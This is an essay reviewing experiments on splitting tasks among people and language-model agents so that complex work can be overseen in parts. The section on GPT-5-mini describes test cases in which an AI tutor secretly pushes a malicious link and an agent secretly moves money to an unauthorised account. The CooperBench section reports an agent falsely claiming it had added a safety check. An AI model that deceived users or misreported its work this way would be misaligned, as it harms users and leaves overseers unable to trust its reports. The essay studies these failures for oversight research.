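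The researchers made five articles this way, at an average cost of $3.26 and with about 36 small tasks each. They also paid eight people about the same amount each to write a whole article alone. Other workers rated the group articles at 4.01 out of 5 on average, the individual ones at 3.75, and a Simple English Wikipedia article on the same subject at 3.95. Strangers who don't see the whole article can therefore write a decent one together, at least on a subject whose parts can be written independently, such as a paragraph on museums and one on the subway. Even for such a subject, one bad outline spoiled all the work that other workers based on it.

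The group's advantage may also have come more from effort than from ability. In another trial, the researchers wanted a table comparing cars for a family. No worker would produce one alone, even for more than the $3.70 that the group cost. This result is weak evidence about tasks too hard for one person to understand.

The researchers then tried a harder task, turning a scientific paper into a news story. They worked with two professional journalists to divide it into 31 kinds of subtask. Workers made 262 contributions, at a total cost of about $100. Workers struggled when asked to read the paper and name its most important finding, so the researchers gave them the abstract and an example from another paper instead. Ratings of the opening paragraphs ranged from 1.25 to 6.25 on a seven-point scale.

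None of the openings mentioned an important finding of the paper, that nobody could predict which songs would become popular. Splitting the job may not explain the omission, since the paper's author said that many professional reporters had missed the finding too. People who understood the whole job had designed the split and revised it when it failed. The trial shows that such people can sometimes divide a complex job among strangers, but not that the strangers could have worked out the division themselves.

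A system called Turkomatic let workers plan how to split a job as well as do the work. Without supervision it succeeded only partly. The results improved when the person who had ordered the job could edit the plan and send work back. 1Cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, a set of study notes on the system, attributes the difficulty to workers' limited understanding of what that person wanted. Better instructions would not always solve this, because people often discover what they want only when they see a first attempt.

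Goals and plans can also change once work has begun. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) argue in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* that fixed sequences of tasks therefore hold complex work back. According to 1Cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting*, workers in such a sequence could not switch to a better approach even when they found one. The sequence also encouraged them to concentrate on their own step and forget the final product. Teams whose members had roles and could talk to each other adapted more easily.

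Another system let workers write short stories by alternating between choosing a goal for the whole story and breaking that goal into small edits. They produced better stories than workers who followed a fixed series of improvements. In both cases, people did better when they could return to the whole from time to time.

A reviewer has less need for this freedom, because a finished plan doesn't change during the review. But a reviewer may still notice that the question on the sheet is the wrong one. In the battery factory, the ventilation engineer might have wondered how many people would really be in the room, and a form with only "approve" and "reject" boxes would have given the engineer nowhere to ask.

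### Splitting a program to make it easier to repair

The clearest success comes from an experiment in which people could see both the parts and the whole. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-4 write programs for competition problems and asked people to repair the ones that failed. Their method first rewrote each program as a set of short functions with names and descriptions. It checked that the new version gave the same outputs on the tests, so the rewriting did not fix the program.

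The 30 participants spent 177 hours on the work. Eleven were experts, including six medallists from national or international programming olympiads. The other 19 could solve medium-level practice problems but rarely hard ones. On 30 test problems, the split raised the number of programs that non-experts repaired completely from nine (30%) to 19 (63.3%), and the number that experts repaired from 17 (56.7%) to 27 (90%). Non-experts with the split therefore did slightly better than experts without it. The widely quoted figure of "33.3% more problems" is a gain of 33.3 percentage points, and non-experts more than doubled their successes.

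Wen and colleagues measured how useful a split was by what people achieved with it. If q(t) is the share of tests that a program passes after someone has worked on it for t minutes, the "assistive value" of a split over a session of T minutes is

∫₀ᵀ q(t) dt

For example, suppose a program passes half its tests at first. If someone fixes it after 20 minutes of a 40-minute session, the value is 0.5 × 20 + 1 × 20 = 30. If a better split lets them fix it after 10 minutes, the value rises to 35. GPT-4 received five pairs of better and worse splits from real repair sessions, along with people's comments on them. It used these examples to criticise, revise and rank new splits.

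People were bad at predicting which splits would help. When they chose between two splits without attempting the repair, they picked the more useful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 picked it 78.1% of the time with the help of the examples. People's poor predictions may partly explain why Ought's players struggled to find good strategies. They also suggest that developers should measure how useful a split is instead of relying on how sensible it looks.

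In one case, the way a program was split revealed entanglement. The program was for a puzzle about opening and closing doors, and its function for all the doors called another function for a single door. This made it obvious that the program treated each door separately, although the doors affected one another. The programmers could find the mistake because they knew the puzzle. A reviewer who saw only the function for a single door might well have approved it.

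The experiment is therefore evidence that splitting a task helps people understand the whole, but it does not settle whether they can manage without seeing the whole. The programmers could also run tests, which reviewers of a safety assessment or a factory plan usually can't. The failures were GPT-4's ordinary mistakes, and Wen and colleagues did not test the subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

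### When an AI system chooses the parts

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried splitting on a much wider range of questions. They used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and selected 191 questions about which it was unusually unsure. The model split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. It passed about a fifth of the subtasks to people because its confidence was below 0.8. It then combined all the answers into a final one.

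The 59 participants had experience checking facts and evaluating AI models but were not experts in the subjects. They saw the original question and the full list of subtasks, so this was not a test of isolated reviewers either. Xu and colleagues used 69 of the questions to tune their methods and compared results on the other 122. The table gives the number of correct answers, using a majority vote where several people answered the same question.

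| Type of question | Questions | People alone | AI alone | People and AI with subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that require a search | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Logic and language puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Expert science questions | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
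| Total | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

The gains in the first three rows, of 10, 25 and 18 percentage points, come from only eight questions in total. A simple way to judge how much luck could explain is to take the questions on which two methods disagreed and calculate how often coin tosses would come out at least as one-sided. When people alone are compared with the subtask method, the chance is at least one in two for the factual questions, at least one in eight for the stories, and between one in 16 and one in eight for the science questions. It is one in 256 for the questions about suspicious behaviour, so only that result is clearly more than luck.

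People checking parts also contributed almost nothing to the gain on stories. GPT-5-mini passed them only 0.5% of those subtasks, and the method got as many stories right as the model had alone. The factual questions are a better example of useful splitting, because people received nearly half of the subtasks. The answer is typically something like a politician who took up a post in the year of some other event. One person can look up the year without knowing why it matters, and another can then use it to find the politician.

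### The question that disappeared

The study's introduction lists a change of zero points on deception questions, but the detailed results show that the method got all 17 wrong. Each question presented a conversation or a record of an AI agent's actions and asked whether the AI system was behaving suspiciously. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split it into ten subtasks about gardening, including how to remove weeds and keep cats away. In another case, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks on topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks. It answered all of them itself with high confidence.

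In both cases, GPT-5-mini left out the question of whether the AI system was deceiving anyone. It split up the subject of the conversation instead of the judgement it was supposed to make, so more careful answers about weeds could not have helped. The same thing happened in the battery factory, where no one was asked to add up the delays after a leak.

A score of zero is strange for a yes-or-no question. About a third of the conversations in the full collection were innocent, so a method that always answered "not suspicious" should have got several right, unless the selection contained almost no innocent ones. Many of the combined answers may not have addressed the question. If so, the score reflects a failure in the last step more than it reflects whether people can detect deception when they work on parts of the task.

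Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to check whether the assistant's behaviour in each section fits its stated purpose. This would add the missing check, but it might not catch an assistant whose every message is reasonable and whose aim becomes clear only from the direction of the conversation. Another possibility is to show people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted, which is possible only while the record is short enough to read.

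Calling in people only when the model is unsure creates another problem, because it misses the model's confident mistakes. On the deception questions, GPT-5-mini's confidence did not predict whether it was right. Showing people the model's answers doesn't fully solve this. In another part of the study, people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers with explanations, and when the model was wrong, they still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

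### Entanglement or missing expertise

The fall from six correct answers to one on expert science questions has at least two possible causes. One is entanglement, since some of the questions required people to satisfy several constraints at once, for example by combining measurements of a molecule with its symmetry and the reactions that could produce it. The only question answered correctly with the method also fits this explanation, because it was about a sequence of chemical reactions that could be followed one step at a time.

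But the raters who answered the subtasks were not chemists, and splitting a question does not give anyone knowledge of chemistry. On some questions, GPT-5-mini answered every subtask itself with at least 90% confidence and still reached the wrong conclusion. The raters can't have caused those mistakes, though the model's own lack of knowledge might have.

The starting figure of six out of 12 may also be too high. The correct answer to these questions was always listed first, and people working alone chose the first option 38% of the time, compared with 21% on other multiple-choice questions. Some of their correct answers may have come from this habit.

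Researchers could separate these causes by giving both whole questions and subtasks to chemists and laypeople. If chemists did well on whole questions but badly on the subtasks, the splitting would be the cause. If they did well on both, the cause would be the raters' lack of knowledge. Giving another group subtasks written by a chemist would show whether GPT-5-mini had chosen bad ones. The existing results cover only 12 questions and one model doing the splitting, so researchers can't use them to tell which explanation is right.

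### Short sessions and small trees

A successful trial shows that a task can be split in at least one workable way, while a failed trial shows only that these people did not succeed with the split they had. Some failures would probably disappear with practice, since Ought's relay players needed several attempts to learn what kind of notes to leave. But an oversight scheme has to find good splits for new problems as they arise, so it matters that untrained people often failed to find them.

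Small trials can measure how often people misjudge a single step and what information they lacked when they did. These findings apply to larger trees too, because a larger tree contains more steps of the same kind. But small trials can't show whether later steps would correct such mistakes or make them worse. The arguments about films had only one layer of subclaims, and GPT-5-mini split each question only once, whereas amplification may need many layers.

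Testing deep trees with people would take a lot of labor. If every question had ten subquestions and the tree had five levels below the top, the bottom level would have 100,000 questions. At 90 seconds each, answering them once would take 2,500 hours, and several times as long if several people judged each question.

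## Experiments in which language models worked on parts of a task

Paying people to answer a tree of 100,000 questions would be too expensive, but language models can answer that many quickly. Most experiments with models measure whether a team of them completes a task. Very few have people judge the parts, and the earliest of those is still one of the closest to a real oversight scheme.

### Summarising a book piece by piece

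In 2021, OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The training books averaged more than 100,000 words, but GPT-3 could read only about 1,500 words at a time, so OpenAI used a fixed rule to cut each book into passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one was left. Each round shortened the text by a factor of five to ten, so three rounds at a factor of seven would turn 100,000 words into about 290.

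OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents its book-summarising project as a test of scalable oversight. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes how reviewers wrote and compared summaries of single pieces, and how the model learned from their choices. Reviewers judged each summary only against the text it summarised, which was a passage of the book at the lowest level and a set of other summaries at higher levels. Having people read a whole book for each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much.

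For the final test, two reviewers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. More than 15% of the best model's summaries got a 5 and more than 5% got a 6, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. Ratings for whole books were also significantly lower than ratings for any of the separate pieces.

One reason is that mistakes build up. If each round keeps 90% of what matters, three rounds keep only 73%. A reviewer at a higher level can't see the earlier mistakes, because the summaries they compare against already contain them.

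Other problems came from splitting the book into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model reported a marriage proposal. A reviewer with only that passage would have had little reason to object. Wu and colleagues tried to supply missing context by showing the model its summaries of earlier passages, but this can't help with a clue in a mystery novel that matters only later. Nor does it help when a book shows growing love or resentment through many small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. Leaving them all out loses a main theme of the book. The finished summaries often read like lists of events.

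### Answering subquestions in isolation

Withholding information from the person or model working on a part can also be useful, because it keeps out bias. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a 2023 paper by Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested this. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is called faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A reviewer learns little from checking reasoning that isn't faithful.

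One question was whether the cartoon dog Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. In ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the model reasons freely and then answers. In a second version, it writes subquestions, such as how big a Great Dane is, and answers them while it can still see the original question. In a third version, it answers each subquestion in a separate context that doesn't contain the original question, and then combines the answers. The table gives results for 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

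| | Free reasoning | Subquestions answered together | Subquestions answered in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed when researchers put a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Writing subquestions lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, and answering each one in isolation lowered it by another 3.8. But the final answer depended more on the written reasoning, and a user's wrong suggestion had much less effect. A model that sees only a subquestion, such as one about Great Danes, can't tell which final answer the user prefers. The suggestion can still bias the model when it chooses the subquestions or combines the answers.

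The evidence is indirect, since nobody could observe the model's actual reasoning, and it comes from one model of the Claude 1.3 generation. In another test, where the correct answer to every example question was "A", isolation made little difference. Some of the lost accuracy may also be due to poorly worded subquestions. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question, got no useful answer and asked them again.

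The result suggests that a small interface can protect oversight against one kind of shared error. If three reviewers all read the same persuasive introduction to a plan, it may mislead them in the same way. Showing each reviewer only their own part may prevent this.

### What a short message leaves out

*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes more exactly what is lost through isolation. It compares a single AI agent, which keeps everything it has done in one record, with a chain of agents that pass short messages. If messages could be of any length, each agent could pass on its whole record and the chain could do exactly what the single agent does, so any difference between them must come from what the messages leave out.

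Let M be the first agent's full record, m the message it sends, X the next agent's instructions and Y what the next agent has to work out. The relay information loss is what the full record tells about Y minus what the message tells about it:

Δ = I(M; Y | X) − I(m; Y | X)

Each term is a number of bits, counted for someone who already has the instructions. Suppose the next agent has to book a meeting on one of eight equally likely days. The full record identifies the day, which provides 3 bits. The message only narrows it to the first four days, which provides 1 bit, so the loss is 2 bits.

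Leaving things out can also help, because a long record is full of failed searches and other distractions. Yu and colleagues give each message a cost, which rises with the amount of information it carries and falls with the amount that is useful:

cost = I(M; m) − β × I(m; Y | X)

The number β sets how much useful information counts relative to distraction. Passing on the whole record costs H(M) − β × I(M; Y | X), where H(M) is all the information in the record. Subtracting the first cost from the second gives the gain from sending a short message:

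gain = H(M | m) − β × Δ

Splitting helps if H(M | m), which is everything the message leaves out, is larger than β × Δ. For example, when a message leaves out 1,000 bits, 10 of them useful, splitting helps if β is below 100. Yu and colleagues expect β to be higher for stronger models, which are better at finding what they need in a long record. The same message could therefore help a weak model and hurt a strong one.

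The formula is hard to test. The useful information a message loses can't exceed all the information it leaves out, so the gain can be negative only if β is above 1. Yu and colleagues did not measure β, and they judged how long an adequate message needs to be from the nature of each task instead of measuring it. The formula is therefore a way to think about the trade-off, and the support for it comes from the experiments.

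### Separating the split from the loss of context

Replacing a single agent with a team divides the task and leaves each agent with less context. Yu and colleagues used three set-ups to separate the effects of these two changes. In the first, a single agent does the whole task without a prescribed plan. In the second, a single agent works through a planned list of subtasks but keeps its full record. In the third, separate agents do the same subtasks and pass short messages. Comparing the second and third shows the effect of losing context, since the task is split the same way in both.

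The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, from replacing the full record with short messages.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B (weakest) | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B (strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores in a text game | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| Collecting facts from the web | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| Travel plans: common-sense checks | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| Online shopping | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
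| Office work across several programs | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| Travel plans: constraints on the whole trip | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |

The last row covers requirements such as a total budget, which no single part of the trip can satisfy. Short messages helped the two weaker models but badly hurt the strongest one. The results show how much the starting points differed when they are converted to trips.

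| Trips out of 180 that met every such constraint | One agent, no set plan | One agent, planned subtasks, full record | Separate agents, short messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 2 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78 | 88 | 46 |

One request was for a three-day trip from Oakland to Tucson for at most $1,400. With the full record, GPT-4o-mini did not book anywhere to stay, while its team of separate agents produced a valid plan. Qwen3.5-27B stayed within the budget with the full record, but its team planned a trip that cost $1,599. The researchers gave the budget only to the step that put the plan together, so none of the agents choosing flights, rooms and restaurants had it.

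The loss of 23.3 points is therefore partly due to a decision to withhold one short number. Including it would have supplied missing context, but the choices of flight and room also interact, and the agent choosing a room would still not have known how much of the budget the flights had used. Giving each agent a fixed share of the budget would solve this, but it would rule out some good trips with expensive flights and cheap rooms.

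The other rows support the theory less clearly. The gains shrink steadily from the weakest model to the strongest in only two of the six rows. The strongest model's loss on office work amounts to three tasks out of 210. For household chores, much of the gain only made up for harm done by the planned list. With the weakest model, an agent with no set plan did as well as the separate agents, and with the other two models it did better.

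Yu and colleagues also removed needed information from messages, which lowered scores, as expected. On household chores, the strongest model lost the most, 5.2 points compared with 1.5 for each of the others. On shopping, however, it lost only 1.0 point, while GPT-4o-mini lost 7.8. The results therefore give mixed support to the idea that missing information lowers stronger models' scores more.

A message may give the next agent everything it needs but leave out an early detail that a later subtask depends on, like the clue in the mystery novel. To avoid this, whoever writes the message would have to consider what every later subtask requires.

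### Teams with and without a central check

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on a wider range of work. They tested 260 combinations of model, team and task, with the same tools, instructions and computing budget for each. Compared with a single agent, the best team result was 80.8% better, on financial analysis, which divides well. The worst was 70.0% lower, on planning in a game, where each step depends on earlier ones. These percentages are relative, so if a single agent solved 30% of tasks, a team would solve about 54% with the improvement and 9% with the decline. Every kind of team did at least 39% worse than a single agent on the planning tasks.

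Teams of language models amplified errors 17.2 times when their members worked separately and nobody checked the results, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the results before combining them. The coordinator was also a language model, so this isn't direct evidence about human reviewers, but it suggests that checking partial results before combining them catches many errors.

Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict how well a given team would do. It explained a little over a third of the variation in results (R² = 0.373). It did better at the easier task of predicting which kind of team would do best, which it got right for 87% of the combinations held back for testing. Some of the losses may have little to do with entanglement, because team members shared a fixed amount of computing power, so each had less to work with.

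### Which tasks are worth splitting

*Spine-Branch Coordination for Multi-agent Computer Use* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, August 2026) shows that where a task is divided matters a great deal. The agents in the study operate computers by clicking and typing, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). One agent can easily send another a file, but two running machines with different logins, open windows and unsaved changes can't be merged. The researchers therefore kept all work that changes the machine in one continuous sequence, while other agents only gathered information and returned it as a file.

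On 200 long web tasks, the strongest of the three worker models succeeded 55.0% of the time alone. An earlier splitting method, which ignored the problem with merging, lowered this to 50.5%, and the new method raised it to 67.0%. The teams in the new system also took about 170 actions per task, compared with 74 for the single agent, so the better splitting method may not explain the whole gain.

The same system did worse on a set of desktop tasks. A planning model split 65 of them, and the average score fell from 0.22 to 0.16. Almost all of the drop came from 21 tasks on which the team ran out of time. On the other 44, the team and the single agent did equally well. Many of the parts were trivial, such as reading a PDF, which took only a few steps. When the researchers told the planner to split off only independent and substantial work, about 18% of the tasks qualified. On those 19 tasks,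 the team scored 0.17 and the single agent 0.12, but the sample is too small to settle much.

People may be able to check more than 18% of such tasks in parts, because the figure is a planner's judgement of where delegation saves effort. Reading a short PDF, for example, is hardly worth delegating but very easy to check.

In *When to Use Subagents* (October 2026), Yuan, Wu and colleagues looked for a general rule. They draw an agent's work as a network in which each step is a point, linked to any later step that needed it. Some links are bridges, meaning that removing one splits the network in two. The work on one side of a bridge needs only a single step from the other side, so a small interface is enough.

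The researchers tested four ways of splitting tasks with two models from 2026. On coding tasks, where they found few bridges, a single agent did better in 15 of 16 comparisons. On research and everyday tasks, where they found more, splitting did better in 13 of 16. Using more agents than a task had natural parts made results worse. On the everyday tasks, which had 2.8 bridges on average, the researchers' own method scored 71.8 with up to four agents but 64.0 with up to six.

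### Coding agents that have to agree

The agents in Yu and colleagues' study could send only short reports. *CooperBench*, a set of 652 programming tasks, tests what happens when agents can discuss anything they like. Each of two agents adds a different feature to the same program and sees only its own assignment. People first wrote a version containing all the features, so the features are compatible, but they usually affect the same code. A pair succeeds only if the combined program passes the tests for both features.

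*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, with each agent building one of two features, succeeded about 25% of the time. This was roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may cooperate better.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, yet pairs that could talk did not succeed significantly more often than pairs that could not. Messages did help them avoid editing the same lines. When an agent's first message included a plan, 29.4% of pairs had conflicting edits, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But one pair agreed exactly who would edit what, made edits that didn't conflict, and still produced a program that failed when it ran, because they had never discussed the values that their code had to share.

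Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find their causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, for example by reporting that it had added a safety check that was not in the code. The remaining 26% were breakdowns in communication, such as a question that got no answer. Most of the failures therefore happened even though the agents had a way to share the necessary information. The agents coordinated poorly, but the study did not test human pairs, so it does not show how much of the difficulty comes from the tasks themselves.

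Success fell further as teams grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four on 46 tasks. Some decline is expected if each additional agent brings another feature that has to work, but this decline was steeper than independent failures would produce. With independent failures, 68.6% for two features would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four.

### Doing the work in parts and checking it in parts

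These studies score finished work against tests or known answers. People judged individual parts only in the book project, which didn't measure whether those reviewers could tell that the whole was bad. Reviewers could easily catch a team's failure or almost always miss it, depending on the kind of failure.

Reviewers could easily catch the problem with the Tucson trip without any of them seeing the whole plan. One could report the price of the flights, another the price of the room and another the cost of the meals, and someone could add these up and compare the total with $1,400. So the task on which isolation hurt the strongest model most may be one of the easiest to check in pieces, provided someone asks for the total.

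In one of Yu and colleagues' office tasks, the request, made on Thursday 30 November, was to create a task due "next Friday". The first agent read this as 1 December, when the correct answer was 8 December, and passed on only the date. The second agent entered that date. Someone reviewing the first agent, with the request and a calendar, could notice the mistake, but a reviewer of the second agent would see it follow its instructions perfectly. People also disagree about what "next Friday" means, so even the first reviewer might miss the mistake.

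The error made by the two coding agents that never discussed their shared values would be harder to catch. Each change might look correct to someone who saw only that change. The automatic check for conflicting edits found none, and the error appeared only when the combined program ran.

Good results from teams don't show that their work is checkable either, because these agents had no reason to hide their mistakes.

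Researchers could test reviewers on failures they already have. For each pair of coding agents, one group of programmers could judge a single agent's change, a second group could also read the messages between the agents, and a third could see the combined program. None of the programmers could run the code. Including pairs that succeeded would show whether reviewers were finding real faults or just rejecting everything. The difference in accuracy between the first and third groups would measure how much reviewers lose by seeing only one part, and the second group's results would show how much of that loss an interface that includes the messages can recover.

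### Stronger models and the reason to split

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent solved more than 45% of the tasks. The travel results also suggest that stronger models gain less from splitting. If so, developers will have less reason to divide work, and reviewers may have no ready-made parts to check.

But later results don't fit a simple threshold. Zhang and colleagues' three worker models solved 24%, 42% and 55% of the web tasks alone, and the new way of splitting added 20, 22.5 and 12 percentage points. The strongest model gained the least, but it still improved despite starting above 45%. Yuan and colleagues also found gains on research and everyday tasks with much newer models than Yu and colleagues had used. Stronger models probably need splitting less, but a good split can still help them on some tasks.

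People's need for tasks to be split doesn't shrink in the same way as models' need. A better model can keep track of a longer record, while a reviewer can read no more than before and may have more to read as models take on longer tasks. Developers could insist that models work in parts so that people can follow the work. In Radhakrishnan and colleagues' study, this lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points compared with free reasoning, which many developers might accept. In the travel study, it reduced the strongest model's successful trips from 88 to 46.

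The alternative is to let one agent do the whole task and divide only the checking. This keeps the agent's performance but gives up the protection from bias that isolated subquestions provide. Someone also has to decide where to divide the record, which may be easier after the work is done than before. When Yuan and colleagues' agents had to predict the bridges in everyday tasks as they worked, the best methods scored about 0.66 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and false bridges. The researchers could mark the bridges afterwards because they could then see which steps had depended on which.

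But such a network contains only the links that the agent used. Suppose one agent had written the whole plan for the battery factory and chosen the emergency fans without considering how long the sensor takes to confirm a leak. Its record would contain no link between the fans and the sensor. A reviewer who used the recorded links to divide the plan would send the fans and the sensor to different people, even though the connection between them made the plan dangerous.

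## Evidence from software: when modules can be built and reviewed separately

Software is a good place to look for links between parts. Code usually has to name whatever it uses elsewhere, so a tool can list many of the links automatically. Programmers have also divided large programs among teams for decades, and researchers have studied how well those divisions worked.

### One program divided in two ways

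In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing a small program. The program indexes lines of text, such as book titles, so that a reader can look up a title by any of its words. It repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end until every word has come first once, then sorts all the results alphabetically. For example, "the old sea" produces the entries "the old sea", "old sea the" and "sea the old".

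The first and more obvious division follows the order of the work. One module reads the lines into memory, others make the shifted versions, sort them and print them, and a fifth runs the other four in sequence. These modules share tables in memory, so their programmers must agree on the exact format first. In the second division, a separate storage module holds the lines. The other modules can use them only through simple requests, such as one for the third character of the second word in line 7, and only the storage module's programmer needs to know how the memory is arranged. Parnas called this principle "information hiding". Each module contains a decision that might change, and its interface reveals as little as possible about it.

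Parnas then considered five decisions that someone might later want to change, and which modules each change would affect.

| Decision that changes | Modules affected when divided by steps (of 5) | Modules affected when divided by decisions (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping all the lines in memory at once | 5 | 1 |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | 5 | 1 |
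| Storing an index of the shifted lines, not the lines themselves | 3 | 1 |
| Sorting the whole list once, before printing | at least 2 | 1 |

Both versions work, and could even be identical once a computer has translated them into machine instructions. They differ only in who is responsible for what and how much each person needs to know about the others' work. How well a task can be split therefore depends on where someone divides it as well as on the task itself.

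How a program is divided also affects how easily people can review it. To understand the printing module in the first division, a reader needs to know something about how the program reads, shifts and sorts the lines. Parnas thought that people could understand the first division only as a whole, but could understand the second division one module at a time. He called this a subjective judgement and did not test it on readers, and the program was small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two.

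Parnas also found a mistake in his own second division. He had specified the order in which the shifting module should list its results, although the other modules did not need this. The extra detail ruled out a simpler design that produced the shifted lines in alphabetical order from the start. Information hiding also depends on foresight, since it protects the other modules only from changes the designer anticipated.

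### Requirements that run through every part

Some requirements, such as security and logging, affect many modules however the software is divided. If a bank has to keep a record of every payment, every module that moves money needs code to record payments.

*N Degrees of Separation* (Tarr, Ossher and colleagues, 1999) describes a program that handles arithmetic expressions. Each kind of expression, such as a number or a sum, has its own module, which can evaluate, display and check expressions of that kind. When users later ask to save expressions, the programmers have to add code for saving and loading to every module, including every place where the program reads or changes an expression.

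Tarr and colleagues say such a requirement is "scattered" across the modules, and that code for different requirements is "tangled" within each one. Dividing the program by feature would put the code for saving in one place, but then anyone adding a new kind of expression would have to change every feature. The features also affect each other. If users can add their own style checks, the program has to save information about those checks along with the expressions. Tarr and colleagues call reliance on a single way of dividing a program the "tyranny of the dominant decomposition".

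A reviewer who sees only the module for sums can confirm that the program saves sums correctly, but not that it saves every other kind of expression. Tarr and colleagues propose tools for dividing the same software in several overlapping ways at once. This should be easier for reviewers than for programmers, because reviewers can reread finished code feature by feature without rewriting it, though that would roughly double the reading.

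In the battery factory, a second review divided by type of emergency would have shown one person everything that happens after a vapour leak.

### Teams and the structure of what they build

In 1968, Melvin Conway argued that organisations produce designs that are "copies of the communication structures of these organizations". He reasoned that two components rarely work together by luck, so their designers must have agreed on an interface. If the designers never spoke, the components will have no working link, though they may still affect each other in unplanned ways. Management researchers call the broader idea the mirroring hypothesis, which predicts that people will communicate, work in the same place or share an employer when the components they work on depend on each other.

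*The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 studies, mostly from information technology and manufacturing. Of these, 68 examined whether the links between people matched the links between components.

| What the researchers studied | Studies | Strong match | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industries | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Work within one firm | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
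| Buyers and suppliers | 17 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| How firms manage knowledge | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Alliances between firms | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Open collaborative projects | 18 | 5 | 3 | 10 |

Of the studies of firms, 70% found a strong match and 8% found none. Of the studies of open collaborative projects, most of which made software, 28% found a strong match and 56% found none.

The other 74 studies examined how well organisations performed, and 64 of these were about firms. In ten, firms did badly after what Colfer and Baldwin call premature modularization, which means dividing work before anyone understands how the parts affect one another. Chrysler made a similar mistake when it gave a supplier written specifications for the windscreen wipers of the Jeep Cherokee. The supplier did not understand some of them, the design failed, and the two firms had to start again. Their second attempt, with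 face-to-face meetings and daily phone calls, succeeded.

In another 20 studies, firms did well with a partial match, often because they understood parts of the product that they didn't make. For example, a firm that assembles a complex product may buy most of the components but employ engineers who understand them and can notice when one component affects another. None of the studies found firms doing badly with this approach, but Colfer and Baldwin point out that management researchers tend to choose successful firms. In an oversight scheme, whoever combines the reviewers' answers has a similar job and may also need to understand more than the answers themselves.

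### Open and commercial versions of the same product

MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, tested the mirroring hypothesis on pairs of programs that do the same job. In each pair, a large, scattered group of volunteers had written one program and a small, close-knit team the other. For example, one version of the Linux operating system credited 515 contributors, whose email addresses suggested they came from 54 countries.

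The researchers used a tool to find every case in which code in one file used a function in another. They then calculated each program's "propagation cost", the average share of its files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through a chain of other files. For a program with N files, this is

propagation cost = (pairs in which one file depends on the other) / N²

where the pairs include indirect links and each file counts as depending on itself. Suppose a program has six files. File A uses B and C, B uses D, C uses E, and E uses F. There are only five direct links, but A also depends indirectly on D, E and F, and C depends indirectly on F. Adding each file's dependence on itself brings the total to 15 out of 36, or 42%.

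| Type of program | Volunteers | Close-knit team |
|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | 7.7% | 47.1% |
| Word processor | 8.3% | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | 23.6% | 54.3% |
| Operating system (Linux and Solaris) | 7.2% | 22.6% |
| Operating system (Linux and XNU) | 7.2% | 24.8% |
| Database | 11.3% | 43.2% |

The close-knit teams' software had 2.3 to 6.1 times the propagation cost of the volunteers' software. In Solaris, a change to one file could affect more than 2,400 others on average, though most changes would presumably affect far fewer. The pattern of the links mattered more than their number. The close-knit team's spreadsheet program had slightly fewer direct links for its size than the volunteers' program, but more than twice the propagation cost.

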